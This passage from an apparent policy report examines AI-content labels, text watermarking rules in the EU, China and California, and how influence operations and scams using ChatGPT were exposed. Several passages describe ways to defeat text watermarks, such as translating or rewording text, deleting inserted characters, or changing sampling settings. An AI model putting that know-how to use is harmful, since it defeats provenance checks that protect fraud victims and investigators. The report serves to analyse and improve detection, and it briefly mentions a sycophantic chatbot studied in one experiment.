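which gives c = 1/6. If labels covered less than about 17% of deceptive posts, including those made by people, they would on average make deceptive posts more believable. This assumes that the gain stays the same however few labels people see, which probably exaggerates the harm when labels are very rare. But coverage that low is realistic. In early 2024, the classifiers that Macko and colleagues used flagged only about 2% of fact-checked social media posts as machine-written, so even a label on every one of those would fall far short.

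Altay and Gilardi found no such effect for headlines, but their result doesn't rule out a small one. In their second experiment, labelling some headlines changed ratings of the unlabelled ones by 0.04 points, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.11. An effect a fifth the size of the label's own would have been about 0.02 points, too small for the experiment to detect.

Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues (2025), in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, tested all three effects together. They showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the US and the EU. Half of the posts made true claims and half made false ones, and each set had equal numbers of AI-generated and human-made images. One group saw no labels, another saw "AI-generated" on every AI image, and a third group saw labels with deliberate mistakes.

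Among people who saw labels, belief in false claims with AI images fell from 17.9% to 15.1%. But their belief in false claims overall stayed at 28%, because they became more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, such as real photographs taken out of context. That increase must have been about as large as the decrease for AI images. Belief in true claims fell from 43% to 41%. Almost all of that drop came from true claims with AI images, so belief in those claims fell by roughly four percentage points.

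So the labels reduced belief in one kind of falsehood but increased belief in another, and they made people doubt some true claims. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true from false, though this result was only just statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people may treat a missing label as a sign of truth, or that looking out for AI distracts them from older forms of deception. People were more likely to believe posts with AI images that lacked the label they should have had. Participants still liked the labels, and about three quarters of those who saw them wanted them on real platforms.

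### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from measuring different things.

| Experiment | Content | Belief or perceived accuracy | Willingness to share | Attitude to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi, first experiment | True and false headlines | Down 0.21 on a six-point scale | No clear change | Not measured |
| Altay and Gilardi, second experiment | True and false headlines | Down 0.12 on a six-point scale | No clear change | Not measured |
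| Wang and colleagues | News article | Down 0.16 on a five-point scale | Not measured | No clear change |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Policy messages | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Wittenberg and colleagues, first experiment | Misleading images | Down 0.14 SD | No clear change | Not measured |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Real and AI images | Down 0.27 SD | Not measured | Not measured |

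Labels usually lower people's opinion of an item slightly, but have less effect on what they do with it or what they conclude about the issue. Sharing depends on much besides accuracy. In Altay and Gilardi's unlabelled group, people were slightly more willing to share false headlines than true ones, despite rating the false ones far less accurate. Opinions on a policy depend on the argument, which readers can judge without knowing who wrote it. Labels are therefore less of an obstacle to an influence operation that wants to change opinions than to a publisher of invented news.

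In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, participants rated messages 63.5 out of 100 for accuracy with the AI label and 63.9 without it. The margin of error allows for a drop of up to about 2.7 points, which would fit the result of Altay and Gilardi's second experiment but not the larger drop that Wang and colleagues found. The word "expert" probably partly explains why the label did not clearly lower the ratings.

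*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing the use of AI lowered trust in the author. But people who trust the author less don't always ignore the message. In one study that *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes, people who learned that advice came from AI thought its source less competent, yet rated the advice as highly as before and were just as willing to use it.

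In two experiments on political images, *It Works When It Works* found that labels made people think humans had played a smaller part in creating an image, without changing how true they thought it was or whether they would engage with it. Wittenberg and colleagues also asked how true people thought the content was and found that labels lowered it, so the choice of images or the wording may explain the different results.

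Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, tested AI labels on science posts in an experiment with 433 people. According to The Debrief, the label made misinformation more credible and correct information less credible. A label with this effect would be harmful, but the other experiments with both true and false content found that labels lowered belief in both, and one fairly small study is not enough to overturn them.

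Surveys of intentions may also miss changes in behaviour. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how platforms label AI content, cites two recent papers reporting that engagement can fall when content carries an AI label. If so, honest users have a reason not to disclose that they used AI, and labels that rely on disclosure would cover less of the AI content on a platform.

### Scam messages

None of these experiments tested AI labels on phishing emails, fake reviews or romance scammers' messages. Applying the results to fraud takes some guesswork, because people reading a headline judge whether a claim is true, while the main deception in a phishing email is about who sent it.

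Headline experiments also report averages across all participants, while fraud depends on the few people who respond. In the German phishing trial, 10% of employees clicked on the model's tailored emails. A label that made only the other 90% more suspicious would not have prevented any of those clicks. Researchers also ask participants in label experiments to rate accuracy, which may make them more careful than a person clearing an inbox.

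A scammer can also explain away an AI label. Altay and Gilardi's label had no measurable effect when participants believed AI had only polished the text. Someone posing as a foreign businessman could say he uses a chatbot to correct his English, as many honest people do.

The closest evidence is an experiment on trust in strangers by Jakesch and colleagues, which *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* summarises. Participants read human-written profiles of Airbnb hosts. They trusted a host less when told that AI had written the profile, but only if they thought they were seeing a mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles. A dating site that labelled some of its messages would create such a mixture.

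Labels on chatbots look less promising. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested them on 2,610 people using an AI system that flattered them and agreed with them too readily. A basic notice that the system was AI changed none of their perceptions. Explicit warnings about flattery lowered trust slightly but did not reduce the system's influence. The participants presumably already knew they were talking to a machine. A label might work much better on messages to a romance scam victim, who does not know this, than on any headline.

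A phishing trial like the German one could test labels on email directly. Researchers could send the same machine-written emails with and without a label and count the clicks. They would also need to send unlabelled scams written by people, to see whether employees who were used to labels became more likely to trust an email without one.

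## Which text is marked in practice, and who can check it

A platform can base a label on a watermark only if the model's provider marked the text and the platform can run that provider's detector. Until the summer of 2026, providers marked very little text. Google had been adding SynthID-Text to Gemini's answers since 2024. In a Substack newsletter reviewing the industry shortly before the EU settled its rules, mvidmar counted Google as the only operator worldwide with a text watermark in production.

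OpenAI also had a working watermark but chose not to use it. In August 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that the tool had been ready for about a year and that, according to internal documents, it was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT wrote enough text. OpenAI replied that it was still weighing the risks. Users could defeat the watermark by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between the words and then deleting the characters. The last method works because each word choice depends on the preceding tokens as well as the key, and deleting the characters changes those tokens. The company also feared that a watermark would stigmatise people who use AI to help write in a second language.

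The newspaper also described two surveys from April 2023. In one, people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. But in the other, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use the chatbot less if OpenAI watermarked its text and a rival did not.

### Why companies did not mark text voluntarily

The survey of users shows that a company risks losing customers if it watermarks its text and its rivals do not. Most of the benefit goes to people who may never use its product, and even that benefit may be small, since deceivers can switch to those rivals too. The customers who leave need not be deceivers. A consultant may simply not want clients to know that a chatbot drafted a report.

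OpenAI's technical objection probably explains less than the commercial one. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes how the company began attaching signed metadata to its images in 2024, even though converting the file or taking a screenshot can remove it. Text watermarking does pose a greater risk to honest users, because a detector sometimes flags human writing by chance, whereas a valid digital signature is very unlikely to appear on the wrong file.

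A watermarking law that applies to every competitor removes much of the commercial risk, because users who dislike the watermark have fewer unmarked products to switch to.

### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer generative AI systems to mark the audio, images, video and text these systems produce, so that software can read the mark and detect the content as AI-generated. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, but companies with systems already on the market had until 2 December. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) attributes this extension to the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act. Content from before August needs no mark, according to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*.

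On 1 December, the headline of Jonniaux (2026), in *AI Act*, said that from the next day ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would have to sign everything they produce. This slightly overstates the requirement, because the Act exempts systems that only assist with standard editing. For example, a letter in which a model has corrected the spelling needs no mark.

The Act leaves the technical details to a voluntary code of practice, but companies that don't follow it must meet the legal requirement in some other way. Verfassungsblog (2026), a blog on constitutional law, reported that the code was adopted on 10 June 2026 and predicted that the European Commission would approve it. Regulators would then presume that companies following the code comply with Article 50. Anthropic signed in July and said there were around 190 signatories.

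*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, lists misinformation, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception among the risks that make marking necessary. Signatories must normally use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark for files that can hold metadata, such as images and some documents. A watermark alone is enough for plain text, because Bontcheva and colleagues regard it as unable to carry metadata. Signatories therefore don't have to use C2PA's scheme for hiding a record in invisible characters.

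Signatories may also log their output and search it later, but logs cannot replace the watermark. The Code treats classifiers and other methods that look for machine-made content without relying on a mark as optional, on the grounds that they were not mature enough to meet the Act's requirements.

#### The 200-token line

The Code exempts "very short text" from watermarking and requires a watermark on plain text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. "Very short" probably means 200 tokens or fewer, although the passage does not define it that way.

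The exemption matters little for a single short message, because detectors miss most marked posts of 40 tokens. But a romance scam consists of many short messages, which a detector can check together. If a scammer's messages average 30 tokens, fourteen of them contain 420 tokens, and OpenAI's detector found about 95% of watermarked passages of roughly that length. If the provider used the exemption to leave every short reply unmarked, even a conversation of thousands of tokens would carry no watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits the company to marking all text from supported models, so it does not use the exemption in this way.

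#### Models without a service

The Code's obligations fall on companies that offer a complete system, such as a chatbot. A company that only releases a model for others to build on may choose to sign, and the Code encourages it to build watermarking into the model. Someone who downloads a model without watermarking and runs it privately may therefore get unmarked text even if every signatory has kept its commitments.

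Signatories also must not sell or promote tools for getting around the marks. This might stop a large AI company from offering a "humanizer", but it doesn't affect the many companies that never signed.

#### Permission to restrict the detectors

Signatories must offer a free detector, and if the general public may see the content, the public must normally be able to use the detector. But watermarks in plain text are less reliable, so Bontcheva and colleagues allow signatories to limit the text detector to verified experts with a legitimate need. A company may still let anyone use its text detector. Any such restriction is meant to last only until better text detectors become standard.

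The experts named in the Code include regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational institutions, civil society organisations and trusted flaggers. EU law requires platforms to give priority to reports of illegal content from trusted flaggers. The list does not include banks, email services or social media platforms. It is not exhaustive, so a provider could admit a bank but has no duty to.

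The restriction is reasonable because a public detector would let deceivers test each draft and reword it until the watermark disappeared. It would also let teachers and employers accuse people based on results they did not understand. But the restriction also excludes most people who could warn a victim. Ball objects that the law promises people clear information when they first see the content, while providers nominally meet this promise with detectors that most people cannot access. Aaronson, who designed OpenAI's first watermark, similarly told Byrne (2026) in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

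### China and California

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require chatbots and writing tools to put a visible notice on or around the text they generate, and require providers to add a hidden record to the metadata of generated files. The rules encourage digital watermarks but do not require them, so a paragraph copied out of a chatbot without the notice may carry no sign of its origin.

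Providers may also supply text without the visible notice if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep a log of the request for at least six months. The log could help investigators trace someone who used the text to deceive, but it would not warn readers.

The Chinese rules are stricter than the EU's Code about what happens after publication. Platforms in China must look for the hidden metadata record and show users a notice when they find one. They must also label content as suspected AI if it has no record but shows other signs of machine generation. The EU's Code only encourages AI companies to work with platforms on building detectors into their services. The Chinese rules therefore address a step in dealing with deception that European law largely leaves open, but the metadata they rely on suits images and documents much better than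 messages.

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, but not text. It requires large providers to mark their content and offer a public detection tool. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, notes that the act applies to providers with at least a million users. Indicator tested the tools of thirteen companies but left out Anthropic, which does not generate photorealistic images or videos. California's law therefore has no equivalent to the European requirement for text, even though many of the largest providers are based there.

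### How the companies responded

Anthropic and OpenAI have both added watermarks to comply with European law, but they made very different choices about whose text to mark.

| Product | Text marked | Access to the text detector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | By default, since 2024 | Early testers from a waiting list, announced in 2025 |
| Claude, including its API and cloud partners | By default, worldwide | Eligible organisations and selected business customers |
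| ChatGPT and Codex | By default for eligible users in the EU | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| OpenAI's API | Only if the customer switches it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Open-weight model on a private computer | Only if the operator adds a watermark | None, unless the operator provides one |

An API is a connection through which customers use a model from their own software. Codex is OpenAI's programming assistant.

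#### Anthropic

In August, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that Anthropic was watermarking text from models launched after 2 August. The company has since extended the watermark to older models. By early December its list of supported models included 19 models, from the new Claude Fable 5.2 back to Claude Opus 3. The watermark also applies when customers use these models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that users cannot turn it off.

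However, Anthropic warns that the watermark on six of the older models may be unreliable if the user changes the temperature or two other settings that control which tokens the model may choose. A deceiver using one of these models through the API might therefore lose the watermark by changing one setting, perhaps without knowing that the text was watermarked.

Anthropic said in August that it marked text worldwide because it had no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. It promised a detection API "soon". The API is now available, but only in a private preview for the kinds of organisation listed in the Code. Selected businesses can also use it to check text from their own use of Claude if the Act obliges them to. A bank might get access on that basis to check its own chatbot's replies, but not messages from people trying to defraud its customers.

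The watermark also covers more than the law requires. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that it applies to text Claude has only proofread, while a publisher can print an article written entirely by AI without a visible label. The Act allows the unlabelled article if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. In practice, honest writers who only have Claude check their grammar will rarely test positive, but an immigrant who has Claude translate a truthful letter to a bank will send a fully marked letter.

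#### OpenAI

OpenAI announced its plan on 5 October. According to Rijo, ChatGPT and Codex would begin marking text for eligible users in the EU over the following weeks, on both free and paid plans. API customers worldwide could turn the watermark on for some models, but it would be off by default. OpenAI was also working with cloud companies to offer the same option and planned to release the technology as open source.

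OpenAI has not explained which models or users are eligible. Its approach depends on the writer being in the EU, so a fraudster elsewhere can send a victim in Paris unmarked text from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations and says that views about its benefits are still developing. That caution is fair, but by limiting the watermark to Europe, OpenAI marks text by default only where the law makes its competitors do the same. One would expect this from a company worried about the result of its 2023 survey.

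OpenAI's detector reports only whether a text contains an OpenAI watermark and does not identify the user. The company decides on each application for access separately, and says it keeps the tool off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Anyone can use its verification tool for images and audio recordings. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, suggests that a newsroom could qualify for access to the text detector, and notes that OpenAI has not said whether it will ever mark text worldwide.

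#### Other developers

Mistral published its Keyrings watermark in December 2026, and Meta's researchers have published TextSeal and TextSeal2. Publishing a design does not mean that any text is marked, and a company that uses its watermark in its own chatbot may still release models that other people can run without it. This matters most for open-weight models. The strongest recent ones come from China and are only a few months behind the best proprietary models.

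#### How users reacted

Mike Masnick's Techdirt article *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) notes that many people were upset by Claude's watermark, although Google already seemed to be doing much the same with Gemini. It links to a Business Insider report on customers who cancelled their subscriptions. A few public cancellations don't show how many customers Anthropic lost, but OpenAI's survey had predicted this kind of reaction if a company marked text and a rival did not.

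Many people complained that watermarks degrade AI writing. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that experts rejected this claim, and most tests on ordinary prose support them. Masnick thinks people are right to be upset, but his objection is that the AI Act addresses a threat that never really materialised and that watermarking will mainly burden people who use AI properly.

The first part of that argument is too broad when applied to text, because language models were writing about half of spam by April 2025 and make tailored phishing much cheaper. The second part is harder to dismiss. Honest users have little reason to avoid a watermark and will keep producing marked text, while deceivers who care about detection can choose a product that doesn't add one.

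### Which deceivers leave a watermark

Whether a deceiver's text carries a watermark now depends on the product, how the deceiver uses it and, for ChatGPT, where the deceiver is. The people who ran DC Weekly used GPT-3 to rewrite news stories. Someone running a similar site today could use OpenAI's API, where the watermark is off unless the user asks for it. If they chose Claude instead, their articles would carry a watermark wherever they lived. The researchers in the German phishing trial wrote their tailored emails with open-weight models, so those emails would not have been watermarked under any of the new rules.

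A scammer who uses ChatGPT from outside the EU also leaves no watermark. A scammer who writes in poor English and has Claude correct only the mistakes leaves none in practice either. Watermarks are most likely to catch people who don't know or care about them and who use Claude, Gemini or, in the EU, ChatGPT. The accounts that posted ChatGPT's refusal messages in 2023 showed that such people exist, but nobody knows what share of deceivers they are.

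Watermarks can help detect only the malicious emails that models write. In April 2025, models wrote an estimated 14% of emails in business email compromise. If all those models had marked their text, and a detector had caught 80% of it, as OpenAI's did on 200-token passages of psychology text, it would have flagged about 11% of the fraudulent emails. If only a third of the machine-written emails had come from products that mark their text, it would have flagged less than 4%. The equivalent figures for spam are about 41% and 14%. Models may write more of both kinds of email today, but the lower figures are still generous, because many emails are shorter than 200 tokens or leave the model less choice of words.

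News articles are long enough to test, and anyone investigating a site can copy them. Most phishing emails are borderline in length. Single posts and reviews are too short to test on their own, but an investigator may be able to combine several from one account.

No one seems to have published an evaluation of whether these watermarks have reduced deception. The results Anthropic and OpenAI have presented concern detection and writing quality. Most of the marking began only in August or later, so there has been little time to measure an effect, and a fall in fraud over a few months could have many other causes.

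### Who could run the check

Checking a message for watermarks requires a separate detector for each provider, and each detector adds another chance of a false match. If an email service used ten detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1%, nearly 10% of unmarked emails would trigger at least one. To bring the combined rate back to 1%, each detector would need a rate of about 0.1%. Under the assumptions used earlier for OpenAI's watermark, that lower rate would reduce detection of 200-token texts from 80% to about 53%.

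Some companies could avoid part of this problem because they own both a model and a communication service. Google has the key to Gemini's watermark and also runs Gmail, so it could test incoming mail without another company's permission. But it could recognise only Gemini's text unless competitors gave it access to their detectors, and it would also flag honest senders who had used Gemini to draft an email.

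Privacy limits these checks too. Under the Code, a provider that offers detection as an online service must treat submitted text as sensitive and delete it as soon as the check is complete. An email service would still have to send customers' private messages to several AI companies, unless those companies supplied software it could run itself, which the Code permits. If messages are end-to-end encrypted, the service cannot read them, so the check would have to run on the user's phone.

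Banks usually have even less text to check. A bank sees a payment and perhaps a short description, while the messages that persuaded the customer are on a dating site or in a private chat. The customer could show them to the bank, but the bank would need access to the detector. A warning that a machine wrote the messages could be valuable at that moment, especially in a romance scam, because the victim could still cancel the payment.

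The organisations that can get access to the detectors mostly work after the text has been published or sent. Journalists and researchers can test a suspicious news site's articles after publication. The police can test a scammer's messages after the victim reports the crime, often when the money has already gone. For these groups, a watermark can be one piece of evidence about who was behind a campaign. The Code helps by requiring signatories to provide a digitally signed and dated copy of the result on request.

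## How known campaigns and scams were found

Investigators were finding deceptive uses of language models years before most providers began marking text. Their accounts show which clues exposed the campaigns and scams, and whether any of those clues came from a provenance tool.

### Chatbot phrases left in posts

Cases are easiest to find when someone publishes a chatbot's refusal by mistake. *Finding Language Models in Influence Operations* (Goldstein and Lohn, 2023) describes thousands of Twitter accounts that posted the same apology for being unable to generate offensive content. Similar messages appeared in Amazon reviews.

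The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, found a network of accounts through one such mistake. According to Thomas (2023), in *Hey, fellow humans!*, an account with a photo of a young woman replied to a tweet from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny by saying that OpenAI's rules on harassment prevented it from fulfilling the request. Starting from that reply, ISD found at least 64 accounts trying to turn pro-Ukraine Americans against Navalny. The accounts suggested that he was secretly cooperating with the Russian government, and many of them posed as Americans.

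The accounts shared vocabulary, topics and hashtags, and posted mostly during working hours. From late September, 56 of them posted each day from Monday to Thursday, 45 on Fridays and between seven and nine on weekend days. Activity picked up at about 8 a.m. Moscow time and had mostly died down by 4 p.m. Thomas found no conclusive evidence of who was responsible.

Goldstein and colleagues had predicted that language models would remove the clue of identical text across accounts, and this campaign allows a rough check. Until September, the accounts often posted the same tweet word for word. After they switched to ChatGPT, the wording varied much more, but they posted on a more regular schedule, which helped to connect them. ISD still needed the refusal message to know where to look. Thomas expects more careful campaigns to go unnoticed, or to leave researchers with suspicions they can't prove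 without data from the platforms.

If ChatGPT had watermarked its text, a detector could have confirmed that it wrote the tweets, provided someone pooled enough of them to test. The detector would not have shown that the accounts were connected, because many unrelated people post text from the same chatbot.

Refusal messages are also easy to filter out and to fake. Goldstein and Lohn note that such a message shows only that a campaign uses a language model or claims to. In OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), the deceptive activity with the widest reach on social media was a hoax about AI use.

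### Evidence from inside the chatbot

Most of the best-documented cases come from OpenAI, which began publishing reports on misuse in February 2024. By October 2025 it had described more than 40 networks, according to that month's edition of its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The company can see both users' requests and the model's output, including drafts, orders from managers and reports to superiors. Its investigators then search the web to find where the text went.

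This method reverses the log search described earlier. Investigators start with the logs and look for matching text online. A match shows where the published text came from, so this is also a provenance method, and it helped far more in these cases than any test of the writing itself.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X. One prompt produced seven tweets, and investigators found six of them on six different X accounts. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and was posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and was posted by an account with 827. Because all six tweets came from the same prompt, the difference in views supports OpenAI's conclusion that audience size mattered more than the use of AI.

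Matching can also work when the wording has changed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes an Iranian operator who apparently had ChatGPT write articles and then rephrased them before publication. OpenAI used its models to compare the meaning of the two versions and concluded that one was very likely a rewrite of the other. Such rewriting could easily have destroyed a watermark.

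It can also work on very short text. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a marketing company in the Philippines that generated thousands of comments, mostly praising President Marcos. The comments were typically no more than ten words long, or about 13 tokens. On the assumptions used earlier for OpenAI's watermark, a detector would catch only about 7% of texts that short. Thirty comments together would be long enough to test, but an outsider would first have to know which thirty came from the same source. OpenAI didn't need to group them this way because it already had the originals.

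In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan an operation to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who is now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the operation, which had evidently gone ahead anyway. OpenAI traced a hashtag from the report to posts on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv. None of this content appeared to come from OpenAI's models, and the user's other reports mentioned Chinese open-weight models running on local machines. A watermark on ChatGPT's text would therefore not have identified the posts. OpenAI discovered the operation only because the user asked ChatGPT for help with the report.

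### Fake experts and journalists

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed a Russian operation and an Iranian one. The Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Some of the reports discussed pay scales and whom to hire or fire. Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) explains that this convinced OpenAI that the Russians probably controlled the centre and were not just observing it.

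The operators also used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for fake recordings. During protests in Bolivia, they circulated a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. OpenAI rated the operation 5 on the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads. The scale runs from 1, for operations that stay within one community or platform, to 6, for those that lead to a change in policy or to violence.

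A text watermark would have been of little use here. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the centre's published material was original research by local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. A text detector also can't test a recording unless someone transcribes it, and a short clip contains few words. Watermark detection might have worked better against the International Burke Institute, another Russian front that OpenAI exposed that summer. Paganini (2026) describes it in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* as a fake think tank that relied on AI-written posts and an invented index of national sovereignty.

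The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered articles about the conflict between the US and Iran to news sites. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles, and one of these outlets had almost two million Facebook followers. The operation's comments on social media attracted little attention. OpenAI rated the operation 4.

An editor can test an unknown freelancer's article before publishing it, so this is one of the few cases where a provenance check could have come in time. But Antoniuk says the operators used ChatGPT to improve their articles. Honest freelancers do this too, and such editing may leave too little of a watermark to detect. Checking whether the journalist exists works better, and it works whether a person or an AI wrote the article.

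Investigators discredited "Dr Manuel Godsin", whose commentary appeared on African news sites, by checking his credentials and photograph. He supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but OpenAI found no trace of him in Norway's research register or the university's library. His photograph matched one of a law student in St Petersburg. A ChatGPT user who probably worked from Russia had written some of the articles, and sometimes asked for text without em-dashes because many readers take them as a sign of AI. Someone removed the dashes from at least one published article and left a garbled sentence.

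A watermark would have survived the deletion of em-dashes. Suppose an 800-token article contains ten em-dashes and the detector uses the previous three tokens to score each token. Deleting the dashes spoils the evidence from about 40 tokens, or 5% of the text, and the detector would still catch almost every such article. A watermark could therefore help most with long articles by careless operators, provided the editor has access to the detector.

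The campaigns with the highest ratings usually placed stories in real news outlets. Language models make such stories easier to write, but their audience comes from the outlet. None of the five operations in OpenAI's May 2024 report scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The Godsin articles reached the low end of 4, although the operation's Facebook pages had little impact. NPR reports a similar pattern in the October 2026 investigation, where false stories placed in established outlets seemed to reach more people than fake accounts did.

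### How scammers used the same tools

OpenAI's fraud cases follow a common pattern of attracting a target, stirring up emotion and then asking for money. In one romance scam from Cambodia, scammers posed as young women and replied to social media posts by men over 40, often about golf. They used ChatGPT mainly to translate private conversations between Chinese and Japanese or English. OpenAI banned the accounts and shared its findings with Meta, which then traced the activity to a new scam compound. Some targets recognised the scam and said so. Other conversations mentioned payments of thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not see whether anyone had sent the money.

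A job scam, also probably from Cambodia, began with text messages to apparently random British phone numbers, one of which belonged to an OpenAI investigator. The scammers promised high pay for trivial tasks and later demanded deposits. They offered more than $5 for a single TikTok "like", which is suspicious because some sellers charge under $10 for a thousand, less than 1/500 of that price. The text messages were followed by a standard WhatsApp greeting, which OpenAI found did not appear to come from its models, so a provenance check on the greeting might well have found nothing.

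In Indonesia, scammers advertised a fake dating agency and connected a chatbot to OpenAI's API to play a flirtatious receptionist. Human workers then used ChatGPT to press targets for larger and larger payments. They also had it write daily reports listing each victim and the amount they hoped to take. A few workers gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking it for tax advice. The scammers' own messages suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of people at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

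The same report describes a scam aimed at people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers posed as lawyers and US officials who could recover the losses, and charged upfront fees. They used ChatGPT mostly for translation, but also to create fake bar association cards. The signs of fraud included missing licences and nonexistent addresses. The FBI had already warned the public about the scheme.

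Translated messages like these would have carried a full watermark if ChatGPT had marked its text. But in the romance scam the conversation moved, often within days, to a secure messaging app, where only the victim could have had the messages checked for a watermark.

OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, up to three times as often as scammers use it to commit them. The estimate doesn't show how often the advice prevented a loss. But someone who pastes in a suspicious message gets an opinion on whether it is a scam, which is more useful to them than knowing whether a machine wrote it.

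### Tips, traces and classifiers

AI companies often start their investigations with evidence from others. A tip from Meta led OpenAI to the Godsin articles, and another led it to a Chinese operation that argued both sides of the American debate on tariffs. After Microsoft exposed a set of Iranian propaganda websites in 2024, OpenAI found related ChatGPT accounts, which led it to an Instagram account. Meta connected that account to an Iranian campaign from 2021.

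Ordinary technical traces can be just as useful. In a phishing operation aimed partly at Taiwan's semiconductor industry, someone registered a ChatGPT account with an email address reportedly also used to send phishing messages. OpenAI could therefore connect the account to the attacks without analysing the style of the emails.

A probable Chinese operation placed articles critical of the United States in Latin American news outlets, including several in Peru. It appears to have paid for at least some of them, since one was labelled "sponsored" and the operator had asked ChatGPT to translate references to receipts from a news organisation. OpenAI rated this operation 4 as well.

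Classifiers have played a smaller part. Goldstein and Lohn wrote in 2023 that investigators had already used them on content farms, websites that publish articles in bulk, usually for advertising revenue. These sites have plenty of text to test, and if a site pretends to have a newsroom, evidence that a machine wrote its articles is close to evidence of the deception. A person still has to check whether the site claims to have a newsroom and whether its stories are false.

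The table groups the main cases by the clue that most helped expose them or link them to a language model. The ratings are OpenAI's, on the six-point scale.

| Main clue | Case | Link to a language model | Reach or losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account activity seen by the provider | Russian think tank in Latin America | Internal reports and forgeries written with ChatGPT | 5 |
| Account activity seen by the provider | Iranian fake journalists | Articles and pitches prepared with ChatGPT | 4 |
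| Account activity seen by the provider | Rybar tweets | Exact matches to ChatGPT's output | 3 |
| Account activity seen by the provider | Romance scam from Cambodia | Conversations translated with ChatGPT | Payments of thousands of dollars discussed |
| Account activity seen by the provider | Indonesian dating scam | ChatGPT accounts and an API chatbot | Possibly thousands of dollars a day |
| Tip from another company | "Dr Manuel Godsin" | Articles drafted with ChatGPT | 4 |
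| Network trace | Phishing aimed at Taiwan's chip industry | Email address shared with a ChatGPT account | Unknown |
| Leftover chatbot phrase | Campaign against Navalny | Refusal message in a reply | Unknown |
| Classifier result | Content farms | Scores on published articles | Unknown |
| Watermark | None | None | None |

### What case reports leave out

These cases are not a representative sample, because OpenAI decides which ones to publish and has an interest in appearing vigilant. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers a subject in which the company has an obvious stake. OpenAI also often leaves out what first drew its attention to an account. That makes sense, since the operators can read the reports too, but it prevents outsiders from judging which methods work best.

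Careless operators are easier to catch, and Goldstein and Lohn warn against drawing broad conclusions from them. An AI company also sees only its own users. Most of the cases in the table come from a company with access to accounts, so the table makes account activity look more important than it would in a complete record of deception.

Measures of harm are weak as well. Much of the evidence about the scams' profits comes from what the scammers typed, and they may have exaggerated to impress their bosses. Ratings of influence operations can change. OpenAI rated one Russian operation 3 largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. Later research by the French government and others found that the partnerships were probably fictional, and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add their content to the sites.

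Banning an operator can have an effect, though perhaps not a lasting one. When OpenAI cut off an operation focused on Azerbaijan in June 2024, the social media accounts it had identified stopped posting throughout the election periods in the EU, Britain and France. The following year, Anthropic exposed an operation that OpenAI linked to the same people. They may have switched to Claude after losing ChatGPT or used both all along, but either way OpenAI's ban did not end their access to language models.

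### Why no case credits a watermark

None of these cases depended on a text watermark, but that is poor evidence against watermarks. Nearly all of them involved ChatGPT, and investigators had no watermark to find because OpenAI began marking its text only in October 2026, mainly for users in the EU. Google started much earlier and has had more time to build up a track record.

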